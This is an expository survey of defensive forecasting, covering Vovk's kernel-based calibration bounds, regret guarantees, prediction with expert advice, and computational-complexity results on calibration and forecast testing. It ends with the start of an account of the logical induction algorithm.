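Vovk proves that no forecaster can improve on the K29* guarantee in the worst case. Whatever Forecaster does, Reality can choose outcomes that make $\|E_T\|^2$ at least the sum of $p_n(1-p_n)\|\Phi_n\|^2$, which is the upper bound that K29* guarantees.

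### Calibration and resolution

The kernel bound covers more than calibration, because $f$ may depend on the background information. Forecasts have good *resolution* if the average forecast matches the frequency of ones on rounds with similar background information. The forecaster who says 50% every day while wet and dry days alternate is calibrated but has no resolution.

Suppose Forecaster knows whether each day is odd or even, and let $K$ be 1 for two days that are both odd or both even, and 0 otherwise. The bound for the function that is 1 on odd days and 0 on even days is then $\sqrt{T}$. Over 10,000 days, his errors on the 5,000 odd days add up to at most 100. If it rains on all of those days, his forecasts for them must average at least 0.98.

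Forecasts can be calibrated and have good resolution but still be badly wrong. Imagine that Forecaster says 30% on half the days of each season and 70% on the other half, and that it rains as follows:

| | Forecast of 30% | Forecast of 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Summer | 60 days out of 100 | 40 days out of 100 |
| Winter | 0 days out of 100 | 100 days out of 100 |

It rains on 30% of the days when Forecaster says 30% and on 70% of the days when he says 70%. In each season, it rains on half the days and his forecasts average 50%. Yet in summer it rains more often after the lower forecast than after the higher one. To detect this, Skeptic must test the forecast and the season together. He can do so with a kernel that compares pairs, each made up of a forecast and its background information. Vovk calls the resulting property calibration-cum-resolution.

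To put a number on calibration, we need to say which functions count as tests. Under *smooth calibration*, they are the functions from forecasts to numbers between 0 and 1 that never change by more than the forecast does. The smooth calibration error is the largest value that

$$\left|\sum_{n=1}^{T} f(p_n)(y_n-p_n)\right|$$

takes for any such $f$. Vovk's kernel for these functions comes from what he calls the Fermi–Sobolev space:

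$$K(p,p') = \tfrac12\min(p,p')^2 + \tfrac12\min(1-p,1-p')^2 + \tfrac56.$$

In this space, $\|f\|^2$ is the square of the function's average value over the interval plus the average of its squared slope. Each of these two terms is at most 1 for the functions we are considering, so $\|f\| \le \sqrt2$. The largest value of $K(p,p)$ is $1/2 + 5/6 = 4/3$, at $p = 0$ and $p = 1$. The kernel bound for K29 therefore gives a smooth calibration error of at most

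$$\sqrt2\times\sqrt{\tfrac43}\times\sqrt{T} \approx 1.63\sqrt{T}.$$

Over 10,000 rounds this is about 163, or 0.016 a round. Perdomo and Recht state a smaller bound, $\sqrt{2T}$, or 0.014 a round, but they leave out the factor $\sqrt{4/3}$ that their general result requires. K29* meets their figure because it lowers the constant to 0.82.

The error of 0.016 a round is for a smooth test, and the guarantee is weaker for tests that change sharply with the forecast. To test whether it rained on about 30% of the days when the forecast was near 30%, we would use a function that is 1 at 0.3 and falls in straight lines to 0 at 0.25 and 0.35. It has a slope of 20 and a norm of about 6.3, so the K29 bound rises to $7.3\sqrt{T}$, or 730 over 10,000 rounds. If the forecasts near 0.3 have a total weight of 1,000, the bound allows an average error of 0.73 among them, which is too large to be useful. After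 a million rounds, with the same share of forecasts near 0.3, it allows an error of 0.073. K29 may do much better on a given sequence, but it needs a lot of data to guarantee a small error in a narrow range.

Classical calibration is stricter because it must hold at each announced value separately, with no weight given to nearby values. Forecaster can achieve it by rounding at random. He first finds a smoothly calibrated forecast, then announces one of the two nearest grid points, with probabilities that keep the average unchanged. On a grid of twentieths, he rounds 0.89 to 0.90 with probability 0.8 and to 0.85 with probability 0.2. The probability of announcing a particular grid point is then a tent-shaped function of the original forecast, like the one we used around 0.3, so he has already defended against it.

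A finer grid makes the tents steeper and the kernel bound worse, while a coarser grid adds more rounding error. With a spacing of $1/N$, the kernel bound grows like $\sqrt{NT}$ and the rounding error like $T/N$. They balance when $N$ is about $T^{1/3}$, which gives a total error of order $T^{2/3}$ instead of $T^{1/2}$. Over a million rounds, $T^{2/3}$ is 10,000 and $T^{1/2}$ is 1,000. The proof limits the error at each grid value separately, so a score that adds the errors over all the values could be larger. When Reality chooses the outcome, she may know the unrounded forecast but not the result of the draw.

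Excellent calibration can be misleading. If we toss a fair coin 10,000 times and always forecast 0.5, the sum of the errors will typically be about 50 in size. By the law of the iterated logarithm, its size will eventually exceed any fixed multiple of $\sqrt{T}$, where $T$ is the number of tosses. With defensive forecasts, the sum stays within a fixed multiple of $\sqrt{T}$, so by this measure they are better than the true probabilities. Vovk calls this the puzzle of the iterated logarithm. He has little doubt that the true probabilities are more useful, but says it is unclear in what respect.

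Defensive forecasts can fail a betting test that the true probabilities would almost certainly pass. Shafer and Vovk have a strategy that makes Skeptic rich if the law of the iterated logarithm fails. If the defensive forecasts stay well away from 0 and 1, their errors are too small to satisfy this law, so Skeptic can get rich by using the strategy against them.

### From forecasts to decisions

People usually want forecasts in order to decide something. The natural rule is to choose the action with the lowest expected loss according to the forecast. We can judge the result by its *regret*, the total loss minus the loss of the best single action, chosen with hindsight. Perdomo and Recht show that defensive forecasts can make the regret small even if the outcomes are not random. Their argument has three steps:

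1. The total loss from Forecaster's actions is close to what it would be on average if each outcome were drawn with the probability he announced.
2. Under those probabilities, his action on each round is at least as good as any fixed action.
3. The total loss from any fixed action is also close to its average under those probabilities.

Steps 1 and 3 hold because Forecaster includes the relevant losses among his features, so a Skeptic who bets on a discrepancy cannot gain much. A related guarantee, outcome indistinguishability, requires the outcomes to look as if they were drawn from the forecasts for a whole class of such comparisons. If the loss from an action never differs by more than $B$ between the two outcomes, the regret after $T$ rounds is at most $2B\sqrt{2T}$. For squared loss, the action is the forecast itself and the loss is $(p-y)^2$, so $B = 1$. Over 10,000 rounds the regret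 is at most 283, or about 0.028 a round, compared with a loss of 0.25 a round for someone who always forecasts 0.5.

The proof again requires continuity, so it doesn't cover some ordinary decisions. Suppose a user loses 1 by carrying an umbrella, whatever the weather, and 4 by getting wet without one. He should carry it when the chance of rain is above 25%. If Reality makes it rain whenever the forecast is below 25% and keeps it dry otherwise, the forecasts of a smoothly calibrated forecaster will gather around 25%, and it will rain on about a quarter of the days. A user who follows the forecasts gets wet on all of those days and carries the umbrella on all the others. He loses $0.25 \times 4 + 0.75 \times 1 = 1.75$ a day on average, compared with 1 if he always carries it.

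He can fix this by randomising near the threshold, so that his chance of carrying the umbrella rises steadily from 0 to 1 as the forecast goes from 24% to 26%. If the forecasts were true probabilities, this would raise his expected loss by at most 0.005 a day compared with the sharp rule. Against this Reality, his average loss falls to about 1, provided she decides on the weather without seeing whether he has taken the umbrella.

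Forecaster can also pursue several goals at once by adding their kernels. For example, he can aim for both smooth calibration and low regret compared with the best linear rule based on the background information. Each added goal makes the guarantees for the others a little weaker, because it raises the largest value of $K(z,z)$. If the second kernel is at most 1 at every $(z,z)$, the constant for smooth calibration rises from 1.63 to 2.16.

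### Competing with experts

If Forecaster knows the loss function in advance, he can often get a much better guarantee. Suppose $N$ experts each announce a probability on every round, and Forecaster wants his total squared loss to be close to that of the best expert. Vovk (2007), in *Defensive forecasting for optimal prediction with expert advice*, opens an account for each expert and lets it hold

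$$\exp\bigl(2\,(\text{Forecaster's loss so far} - \text{the expert's loss so far})\bigr).$$

An account grows when its expert does better than Forecaster. For the account to count as a test, its expected value must not grow if the forecast is right. Suppose the forecast is 0.5 and the expert predicts 0.7. An outcome of 1 multiplies the account by $e^{2(0.25-0.09)} \approx 1.377$, and an outcome of 0 multiplies it by $e^{2(0.25-0.49)} \approx 0.619$. If the forecast is right, the two outcomes are equally likely, so the average multiplier is 0.998. Vovk uses an inequality due to Wassily Hoeffding to prove that the average multiplier is at most 1 for every forecast and expert prediction.

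Each account starts with 1, so together they start with $N$. The accounts change continuously with the forecast, and Forecaster can therefore keep the total from growing. No single account can then exceed $N$ either, and taking logarithms gives

$$\text{Forecaster's loss} \le \text{the expert's loss} + \frac{\ln N}{2}$$

for every expert and after every round. The average loss exceeds the best expert's by at most $\ln N/(2T)$. With 100 experts and 10,000 rounds, this is 0.00023.

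We can compare this with the earlier bound of 283 for squared loss. Suppose 101 experts each repeat one of the forecasts 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1. One of them is always within 0.005 of the best constant forecast, so its loss over 10,000 rounds is at most 0.25 higher. Forecaster's regret against the best constant forecast is therefore less than 2.6. This guarantee is much stronger because Forecaster defends against only one loss function and a short list of rivals. Forecasts with good calibration and resolution have weaker guarantees, but people with different loss functions can use them.

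The exact choice of forecast matters too. If two experts with equal accounts say 0.7 and 0.4, a forecaster who makes the total account the same after either outcome announces about 0.546, while the average is 0.55. The difference is small here, but Vovk reports that a forecaster who always uses the weighted average, with the usual exponential weights, has a worst-case bound of $2\ln N$, four times as large as the bound for a forecaster who equalizes the total account.

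Defensive forecasting gives the same predictions as Vovk's older Aggregating Algorithm, which combines experts in a way that resembles Bayes' rule. Chernov, Kalnishkan and colleagues, in *Supermartingales in Prediction with Expert Advice*, found the agreement surprising because the methods have such different origins. The methods differ when experts may see the forecast before giving their advice. Defensive forecasting then works almost unchanged if the advice depends continuously on the forecast, but Chernov and colleagues had to modify the Aggregating Algorithm substantially.

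Vovk gives a practical use for such second-guessing experts. People tend to make forecasts too close to 0 or 1, so a useful expert might move each forecast a fifth of the way towards 0.5, turning 0.9 into 0.82. If Forecaster includes this expert on his list, his total loss cannot exceed that of his own corrected forecasts by more than $(\ln N)/2$. He can add other corrections to the list, and the same bound holds for each. He cannot include an expert who says 1 whenever the forecast is below 0.5 and 0 otherwise, since Reality could make that expert right every time.

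### What the guarantees leave out

We have now judged forecasts in two ways. Vovk's *Predictions as statements and decisions* separates predictions that are statements about the world from predictions that are only decisions. A statement can be false, and Skeptic's capital is the evidence against it, whereas a decision can only be good or bad, and we measure it by its loss. An investor who divides his money among several stocks is making a "prediction" only in the second sense, because he has not claimed that anything will happen. Vovk also describes an intermediate kind of prediction, which succeeds if it matches observed frequencies, as calibrated forecasts do.

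One form of defensive forecasting, K29, produces forecasts that pass certain tests, and a user can then base decisions on them. Another, the method for experts, is designed directly for a small loss, and its forecasts need not be credible as statements about frequencies.

Perdomo and Recht warn that in both cases the guarantee is only as good as the baseline. If all the experts forecast badly, Forecaster can match the best of them and still forecast badly. If wet and dry days alternate and he is compared only with constant forecasts, he may lose 0.25 a round and have no regret. Adding better experts or more informative background data can help, but he can't work out from the mathematics in advance which ones will be good. He has to judge that from what he knows about the subject.

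The guarantees carry over to ordinary statistical data, so a method designed for a hostile Reality is not necessarily too cautious for such data. Suppose the cases are independent draws from one fixed distribution. Forecaster runs through $n$ past cases and keeps the rule he used at each step. For a new case, he picks one of these rules at random. Perdomo and Recht show that his expected excess loss is at most the total bound for the $n$ rounds, divided by $n$. With 100 experts, squared loss and 1,000 past cases, it is at most 0.0023.

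The method has much less support from real data than from theory. Vovk and colleagues say that K29 performed well on a standard benchmark data set, citing a 2004 working paper by Vovk, but the experiments in their own paper use artificial sequences. More recent work has extended the method to new settings. Perdomo and Recht cite two papers from 2025, one by Cynthia Dwork and colleagues on prediction in networks that change over time and one by Perdomo on social events that respond to the forecasts. In the second setting, low regret means less than it seems to, because regret compares Forecaster's loss with what a fixed action would have lost on the same outcomes, and a different action might have changed those outcomes.

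## How much computation does it take?

For yes-or-no events, defensive forecasting takes little computation. Each halving of the interval in the bisection search requires one evaluation of Skeptic's stake function, so Forecaster needs about $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ evaluations to come within $\varepsilon$ of the root. A precision of one millionth takes about 20 evaluations. The time needed to compute a forecast therefore depends mostly on how long one evaluation takes.

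### Features or a kernel

Suppose Forecaster uses K29 and describes each round by $d$ explicit features. He has to keep only the accumulated error between rounds, a list of $d$ numbers. To find the stake at a forecast $p$, he calculates the features at $p$, multiplies each by the matching entry of the accumulated error, and adds up the products. As Perdomo and Recht note, this takes time proportional to $d$, however many rounds he has played. With 1,000 features and 20 evaluations per round, he does about 20,000 multiplications per round, or about two billion over 100,000 rounds.

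With a kernel, he has to compare the current situation with every earlier one. On round $n$, each evaluation of the stake takes $n-1$ evaluations of the kernel. The last of 100,000 forecasts takes about two million kernel evaluations, and all of them together take

$$20 \times \frac{100{,}000^2}{2} = 10^{11}.$$

A processor that carries out a billion of these operations a second would need 2 seconds for the features and 100 seconds for the kernel. Over ten million rounds, the features would take 200 seconds and the kernel nearly 12 days. The kernel forecaster must also store every past round.

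A precision of one millionth is ample for K29. Suppose the feature list has length at most 1 and changes no faster than the forecast does. After 100,000 rounds, the accumulated error and the slope of the stake function are then both at most about 316. If the forecast is within a millionth of the root, the stake is at most about 0.0003. Each round can add twice this amount to the square of the accumulated error, so all the rounds together add less than 64 to the square's bound of 100,000. This raises the bound on the error itself by only 0.1.

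### Long lists of tests

Features and kernels keep the computation low because all the tests they represent have the same simple form. If Forecaster faces $N$ unrelated betting programs, he has to run all of them to find their combined stake. If each program outputs its whole stake function at once, he runs it once a round instead of 20 times, but the computation still grows in proportion to $N$.

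To defend against all programs of at most $k$ bits, the forecaster needs a list of about $2^{k+1}$ programs, so the length of the list, $N$, doubles with each added bit. Suppose he allows each program 1,000 steps per evaluation and his computer carries out a billion steps a second.

| Longest program | Number of programs | Time for one forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 20 bits | 2 million | 42 seconds |
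| 30 bits | 2 billion | 12 hours |
| 40 bits | 2 trillion | 17 months |

Forty bits hold five characters of ordinary text, too few for most useful programs. The logical induction algorithm also has to work through a growing list of programs.

As experts are added, the bound on Forecaster's extra loss can grow much more slowly than the computation. In the method for competing with experts under squared loss, Forecaster's total loss exceeds the best expert's by at most $(\ln N)/2$, where $N$ is the number of experts. If the experts are all the programs of up to 20 bits, this bound is 7.3, and each further bit adds only 0.35. A forecaster with enough computing power could therefore compete with a very long list of programs and lose little accuracy.

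### From a root to a fixed point

Bisection works because Forecaster can use the sign of the stake at the midpoint to decide which half of the interval to keep. With three or more outcomes, he can't work out which part of the triangle contains a safe forecast from the direction of Skeptic's arrow at one point.

Forecaster has the same problem with several yes-or-no questions if the tests link them. Suppose he forecasts rain in ten cities. Ten separate bisections are enough if Skeptic's stake on each city depends only on the forecast for that city. But if each stake also depends on the forecasts for the other cities, Forecaster has to find all ten numbers together. A grid with a spacing of 0.01 would have $101^{10}$ points, or about $10^{20}$.

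Vovk and colleagues prove with a fixed-point theorem that a safe forecast exists in such cases. We can also go in the other direction and use a defensive forecaster to find fixed points. Let $g$ be any continuous map of the cube $[0,1]^n$ into itself, and let Skeptic stake $S(p) = g(p) - p$. Suppose Forecaster finds a $p$ at which Skeptic can gain at most $\varepsilon^2$, whatever the $n$ outcomes are. Since the gain $S(p)\cdot(y-p)$ is linear in $y$, the same limit holds for every point $y$ of the cube, including $g(p)$. Hence

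$$\|g(p)-p\|^2 \le \varepsilon^2,$$

and $p$ is within $\varepsilon$ of being a fixed point of $g$. A general method for defeating known strategies on linked questions is therefore also a general method for finding approximate fixed points.

### The class PPAD

Computer scientists classify the difficulty of finding fixed points using a class of problems called PPAD, which Christos Papadimitriou defined in 1994. Every problem in the class has a solution, but it may be hard to find. The standard example is a huge network of one-way streets, in which each junction has at most one street leading in and one leading out. A short program gives the neighbours of any junction. We start at a junction with a street out and none in, and have to find another junction where a route begins or ends. There must be one, because the route from our starting point can never return to a junction it has passed.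 But the network may have $2^{100}$ junctions, and every known method needs a very long search in some cases.

A problem is PPAD-hard if an efficient method for solving it would give an efficient method for every problem in the class PPAD. A method is efficient if its running time is polynomial in the size of the problem. Most researchers believe that no efficient method exists for PPAD-hard problems, even with randomisation, but nobody has proved it.

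*Computational Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium in Large Games* (2014) proves that finding an approximate fixed point of a map on the cube $[0,1]^n$ is PPAD-hard for some fixed error $\varepsilon$. This holds even for maps that are quick to compute and never stretch distances by more than a fixed factor. So a deterministic forecaster with many linked questions cannot avoid the difficulty by letting Skeptic gain a small fixed amount on each round.

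### Calibration and Nash equilibria

Skeptic can make the problem hard by choosing an awkward strategy, but Hazan and Kakade (2012), in *(weak) Calibration is Computationally Hard*, give evidence that it is hard even for ordinary tests of calibration. They ask how much computation a deterministic forecaster needs to achieve *weak calibration*, which divides the space of forecasts into small cells and shares each forecast among the corners of its cell. The weights change continuously as the forecast changes, like the tent-shaped functions we used for yes-or-no events.

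They show that an efficient forecaster would give an efficient way to find approximate Nash equilibria in two-player games, where neither player can gain much by changing only his own strategy. Suppose each player has $d$ possible moves. We ask Forecaster to predict the pair of moves and then repeat these steps:

1. Forecaster announces a probability for each of the $d^2$ pairs.
2. Each player chooses a good reply to what the forecast says about the other player. The replies are mixed strategies, and we smooth them so that they change gradually with the forecast.
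3. We draw a pair of moves from these two replies and give it to Forecaster as the outcome.

At the end, we pick a round at random, choose one of the corners near that round's forecast, and return the players' replies to it. If Forecaster is well calibrated, the outcomes on rounds with similar forecasts match those forecasts on average. The outcomes come from the players' replies to the forecasts, so a typical forecast must be close to the replies it produces. Each player is therefore replying well to the other.

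Hazan and Kakade prove that, with a probability above 1/2, this procedure returns strategies from which neither player can gain more than

$$4F + 22\,d\,\varepsilon^{1/3},$$

where $F$ is the bound on the average calibration error and $\varepsilon$ is the size of the cells. If a forecaster could reduce his error to some fixed power of $\varepsilon$ in a total time polynomial in $d$ and $1/\varepsilon$, we could find approximate equilibria equally efficiently. Randomised algorithms could then solve every problem in PPAD in polynomial time.

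The result depends on approximate equilibria being hard to find. *Computing Nash Equilibria* explains that an earlier proof by Chen and Deng covered only errors that shrink exponentially with the number of moves. Hazan and Kakade need a later theorem, which rules out an algorithm whose running time is polynomial in both the number of moves and $1/\varepsilon$.

The calibration must also be extremely fine. For a game with ten moves per player and a permitted gain of 0.1, the second term alone requires $\varepsilon$ below $10^{-10}$. The theorem therefore leaves open whether a forecaster could efficiently achieve a modest, fixed accuracy.

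### What randomising changes

Forecaster can avoid the search for a fixed point if he is allowed to draw his forecast at random and Reality doesn't see the draw before choosing the outcome. He then needs a set of forecasts, with a probability for each, that keeps Skeptic's expected gain close to zero or negative whatever the outcome. *Defensive Generation* (2026) uses this idea to make defensive forecasting efficient in many dimensions.

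One simple method takes $K$ steps. From his current point $p$, Forecaster moves a short distance along Skeptic's arrow $S(p)$. If this takes him outside the permitted set, he returns to its nearest point. After $K$ steps, he draws one of the points he has visited at random and announces it. Suppose no arrow is longer than $B$ and no two permitted points are more than $D$ apart. With a suitable step length, Skeptic's expected gain is at most

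$$\frac{DB}{\sqrt K}.$$

If $D$ and $B$ are both 1, Forecaster can limit the gain to 0.01 with 10,000 steps, whatever the number of dimensions. He would need $10^{12}$ steps to limit it to one millionth. *Defensive Generation* uses a faster algorithm that Zhang and colleagues published in 2025. Its running time is polynomial in the dimension and grows only with $\log(1/\varepsilon)$.

The simple method does not require Skeptic's strategy to be continuous. If the stake jumps from +1 to −1 at 0.5, Forecaster steps back and forth across 0.5. Choosing one of his steps at random is then much like tossing a coin to choose between a forecast below 0.5 and one above it.

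Hazan and Kakade's argument also does not apply when Forecaster randomises, because their players reply to the forecast that Forecaster actually announces. A forecaster who relies on a secret draw gives no guarantee against players who see the result of the draw before they move.

### Calibration with many outcomes

This method lets Forecaster defend against a chosen family of tests, but classical calibration is more demanding. It sums the errors over all distinct forecasts, and the number of possible forecasts is enormous when there are many outcomes.

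Foster and Vohra's original method places a grid over the forecasts. With $d$ outcomes, it needs about $(1/\varepsilon)^d$ rounds to bring the average error down to $\varepsilon$. For yes-or-no events, about $1/\varepsilon^3$ rounds are enough, which is 1,000 rounds for an error of 0.1. For 1,000 outcomes, the grid method would need something like $10^{1000}$ rounds to reach the same error.

Peng (2025), in *High dimensional online calibration in polynomial time*, gave the first method whose number of rounds is polynomial in $d$ for any fixed $\varepsilon$. His forecaster chooses at random among simpler forecasters, each of which announces how often every outcome has occurred in a recent period. The simpler forecasters use periods of different lengths, and each divides the periods of the next longer length into $1/\varepsilon^4$ parts.

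Past frequencies are a poor guide if the outcomes change from one part of a period to the next. But in that case the outcomes within each part are less mixed than in the period as a whole. Peng measures how mixed they are with entropy, which is between 0 and $\ln d$ for $d$ outcomes. Over $L$ levels, entropy can therefore fall by at most $(\ln d)/L$ per level on average. Peng shows that the calibration error is about the square root of this amount, so $L = (\ln d)/\varepsilon^2$ levels are enough for an error of about $\varepsilon$.

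Each round's calculations take little time, since Forecaster only has to keep running averages, but the method needs a very large number of rounds. With ten outcomes and an error of 0.1, these formulas give 230 levels, each dividing its periods into 10,000 parts, so the game needs about $10{,}000^{230} = 10^{920}$ rounds. With $d$ outcomes and the same error, it needs about $d^{921}$. This is polynomial in $d$, but the grid method's $10^d$ is smaller until there are about 3,200 outcomes.

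*High-Dimensional Calibration from Swap Regret* (Fishelson, Golowich and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to other sets of forecasts and other ways of measuring the error. *High-Dimensional Online Calibration from Harmonic Weights* (Fishelson and Mohri, 2026) improves the rates with a simpler algorithm. After each round, Forecaster stores a weighted average of the past outcomes, with weights of $1, 1/3, 1/5, \ldots$ from the newest to the oldest. He then announces one of his stored averages, drawn at random with probabilities proportional to the same weights.

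Suppose the first three days are rainy, dry and snowy. For the fourth day, Forecaster chooses among these forecasts:

| Stored after | Rain | Dry | Snow | Chance that he announces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 13% |
| Day 2 | 25% | 75% | 0% | 22% |
| Day 3 | 13% | 22% | 65% | 65% |

The forecaster doesn't solve any equations or look at a stake function. The algorithm is the same for every set of forecasts and every measure of error. But it defends only against tests of calibration, whereas defensive forecasting in general defends against any test the forecaster knows.

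The next table gives the number of rounds that each method needs to reach an average error of $\varepsilon$. The letter $O$ hides constant factors, and $\tilde O$ also hides logarithms of $1/\varepsilon$.

| Method | One event with $d$ outcomes | $d$ linked yes-or-no events |
|---|---|---|
| Grid | $(1/\varepsilon)^{O(d)}$ | $(1/\varepsilon)^{O(d)}$ |
| Fishelson and colleagues | $d^{\tilde O(1/\varepsilon^2)}$ | $\exp(\tilde O(d/\varepsilon^2))$ |
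| Fishelson and Mohri | $d^{O(1/\varepsilon)}$ | $d^{O(1/\varepsilon)}$ |

These results are compatible with Hazan and Kakade's theorem, which, as Peng points out, concerns deterministic forecasters and errors that shrink as the number of outcomes grows. If $\varepsilon$ stays at 0.1, the exponent $1/\varepsilon$ stays at 10 and the number of rounds is polynomial in $d$, but if $\varepsilon$ is $1/d$, the number of rounds is not polynomial because the exponent grows with $d$.

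Randomisation cannot remove this dependence on precision. Peng proves that every forecaster needs at least about $d^{\log(1/\varepsilon)}$ rounds in the worst case, ignoring constants in the exponent. Fishelson and colleagues prove that the number must exceed

$$\exp\left(c\,\min\{d^{1/14},\varepsilon^{-1/6}\}\right)$$

for some small constant $c$. With enough outcomes, the number of rounds therefore grows exponentially in a power of $1/\varepsilon$. Both bounds hold however fast Forecaster can calculate, because they count rounds. But the second starts to matter only at extreme values. Even if $\varepsilon$ is one millionth, $\varepsilon^{-1/6}$ is only 10, and $d^{1/14}$ does not reach 10 until there are $10^{14}$ outcomes. Much faster methods may still be possible at the accuracies people normally want.

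### A quick test that is hard to pass

Sandroni proved that a forecaster who knows a test can pass it without knowing anything about the outcomes, but he set no limit on how long the forecaster may calculate. In *The Complexity of Forecast Testing*, Fortnow and Vohra (2009) construct a test that runs in linear time, or time proportional to the number of rounds. A forecaster who knows nothing about the outcomes can pass it only if he can solve problems that most computer scientists consider intractable.

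Fortnow and Vohra (2006) explain the idea in an earlier version of the paper with a test based on factoring. We read the sequence of outcomes as a whole number $m$, followed by a list of other numbers. The test has two rules:

- If the list is not the correct prime factorisation of $m$, Forecaster passes.
- If the list is correct, we multiply together the probabilities he gave to the outcomes that make it up. He passes if the product is at least $\varepsilon$, and fails otherwise.

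A forecaster who announces the true probabilities is unlikely to fail. Each $m$ has only one correct list, since the factors must be in descending order. He fails only if this list appears even though its true probability, given $m$, was below $\varepsilon$. The probability of this is less than $\varepsilon$.

An ignorant forecaster has to pass the test on every sequence, including those in which a large $m$ is followed by its correct factors. We can therefore factor $m$ by giving his program $m$ as the first outcomes and then drawing each later outcome at random from its forecasts. The correct factors appear with a probability of at least $\varepsilon$, and we can check them by multiplying. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, the chance that at least one of 500 attempts succeeds is more than 99%. Nobody knows an efficient way to factor large numbers on an ordinary computer, and some widely used encryption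 depends on factoring being hard.

Checking the factors takes polynomial time, which may be more than linear. Fortnow and Vohra therefore pad the end of the sequence with meaningless outcomes until its length is proportional to the checking time.

Their stronger test replaces factoring with the hardest problems in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time. The outcomes encode a conversation in which a prover with unlimited computing power tries to convince a verifier, who has little time but can ask random questions. Forecaster fails if the prover's answers are convincing and he gave them too low a probability, provided he did not give the verifier's random questions too high a probability. To pass the test on every sequence of outcomes, he must be able to produce convincing answers himself, which would allow him to solve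 any problem in PSPACE.

This is consistent with the speed of bisection, which lets Forecaster defeat a known betting strategy in about 20 times the time the strategy itself takes, because the factoring test is not a betting strategy. The test is applied after the factors are on record, whereas a bettor has to choose his stakes before they appear. Suppose an efficient betting strategy multiplied Skeptic's capital by $1/\varepsilon$ whenever Forecaster failed the test. Forecaster could then defeat that strategy efficiently, pass the test on every sequence, and so factor large numbers. If factoring is hard, no such strategy exists. Ville's theorem still gives a betting strategy for the test, but nobody could carry it out in a reasonable time.

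### When Reality's computing power is limited too

In *Can theories be tested?*, Chung, Lui and Pass (2013) reach nearly the opposite conclusion about polynomial-time tests. They call a test complete if a forecaster who knows the distribution of the outcomes passes with high probability. They prove that if a polynomial-time algorithm produces the outcomes, a polynomial-time forecaster who knows nothing about them can pass every complete polynomial-time test with high probability.

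| | Fortnow and Vohra | Chung and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the outcomes? | Reality, with unlimited computing power | Reality, as a polynomial-time algorithm |
| When must Forecaster pass? | On every sequence | On the outcomes this algorithm produces |
| Can an ignorant forecaster pass efficiently? | Not every test, unless certain hard problems are easy | Yes, every complete polynomial-time test |

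Fortnow and Vohra's Reality can pick any number and follow it with its factors, however hard they are to find. A polynomial-time Reality can also follow a hard-to-factor number with its factors if she secretly chooses two large primes, announces their product, and then reveals the primes. This takes her very little computation, but a forecaster who does not know the primes must factor the product to pass the test.

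Chung and colleagues' theorem must exclude this case unless such products are easy to factor. Presumably it applies to a Reality without hidden memory, so that a program can quickly calculate the probability of the next outcome from the earlier ones. A forecaster who doesn't know her rule may then be able to learn it from the record. If Reality has hidden memory, limiting her to polynomial time does not make the forecaster's task easy.

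## How is it related to logical induction?

In the factoring test, Forecaster can see a number but is uncertain about its prime factors because he lacks computing time, not information. Mathematicians are in the same position with any open conjecture. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives an algorithm for such cases. It assigns a probability to every sentence of a formal language, such as the language of arithmetic, and revises the probabilities as proofs come in. Its central component is a defensive forecaster who plays against a mixture of all polynomial-time betting strategies.

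### Probabilities for mathematical sentences

Someone who has not calculated the 87,653rd digit of π might reasonably give a 10% probability to the claim that it is a 7, but this violates the usual rules of probability. If the claim is true, it follows from the axioms of arithmetic, and a statement can't be less probable than something that implies it. A coherent person must therefore be as sure of the digit as she is that 1 + 1 = 2. Garrabrant and colleagues trace recognition of this problem back at least to I. J. Good in 1950.

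Dutch books lead to the same difficulty. A bookmaker who has calculated the digit can make a sure profit from anyone who prices the claim at 0.1, so only someone who knows all of mathematics is safe from every bookmaker. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require only that no betting strategy computable in polynomial time can win an unlimited amount while risking a limited one.

### The logical induction criterion

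The exact statement needs four definitions.

- A *market* is a computable sequence of price lists $P_1, P_2, \ldots$, one for each day. The price $P_n(\varphi)$ is a fraction between 0 and 1. It is what a share in the sentence $\varphi$ costs on day $n$, and the share is worth 1 if $\varphi$ is true and 0 if it is false.
- A *deductive process* is a computable sequence $D_1 \subseteq D_2 \subseteq \cdots$ of finite sets of sentences. We can think of $D_n$ as the theorems that a slow theorem prover has published by day $n$.
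- A *world* labels every sentence true or false. It is *plausible* on day $n$ if it makes every sentence in $D_n$ true and respects the meanings of "not", "and" and "or".
- A *trader* is a sequence $T_1, T_2, \ldots$ of trading strategies. $T_n$ gives the number of shares he buys or sells on day $n$, for finitely many sentences, as a continuous function of the prices up to and including that day. The trader is *efficiently computable* if a program can write down $T_n$ in a time polynomial in $n$.

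Let $W\left(\sum_{i\le n}T_i\right)$ be the trader's net worth after day $n$ according to the world $W$, counting both his cash and his shares. He *exploits* the market if the set

$$\left\{\,W\Bigl(\sum_{i\le n}T_i\Bigr) : n \ge 1,\ W \text{ plausible on day } n\right\}$$

is bounded below but not above. The market satisfies the *logical induction criterion*, relative to the deductive process, if no efficiently computable trader exploits it. Such a market is a *logical inductor*. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable logical inductor exists for every deductive process.

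A plausible world may contain false mathematics. For example, "the digit is a 7" and "the digit is an 8" can both be true in it until the theorem prover publishes something that rules this out. A stricter definition of plausibility would require the reasoner to do calculations she has not had time for.

Suppose the market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 0.5 every day, and the theorem prover publishes a proof on day 10. A trader buys one share a day. On day 9, the sentence is still false in some plausible worlds, and in those he is down 4.50. From day 10 on, it is true in every plausible world. He is up 5 on day 10 and gains another 0.50 each day after that, so he exploits the market.

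A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever settle. Suppose arithmetic proves "$\varphi$ or $\psi$" but neither sentence on its own. If he buys 10 shares of $\varphi$ at 0.20 and 10 of $\psi$ at 0.30, he pays 5. Once the theorem prover outputs "$\varphi$ or $\psi$", at least one of the two sentences is true in every plausible world, so his shares are worth at least 10 and he is at least 5 ahead.

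### Building a logical inductor

The algorithm has to set prices that no efficiently computable trader can exploit. To do this, it combines all the traders into one and defends against that combined trader.

Each trader writes his orders as *expressible features*. These are formulas built from prices and fractions by adding, multiplying, taking the larger of two numbers, and dividing by a number that is never less than 1. An example is $\max(0, \varphi^{*6} - \psi^{*7})$, where $\varphi^{*6}$ stands for the price of $\varphi$ on day 6. If that price is 0.5 and the price of $\psi$ on day 7 is 0.2, the trader buys 0.3 shares. All such formulas are continuous, so they can produce the steep ramp we used earlier but not a jump.

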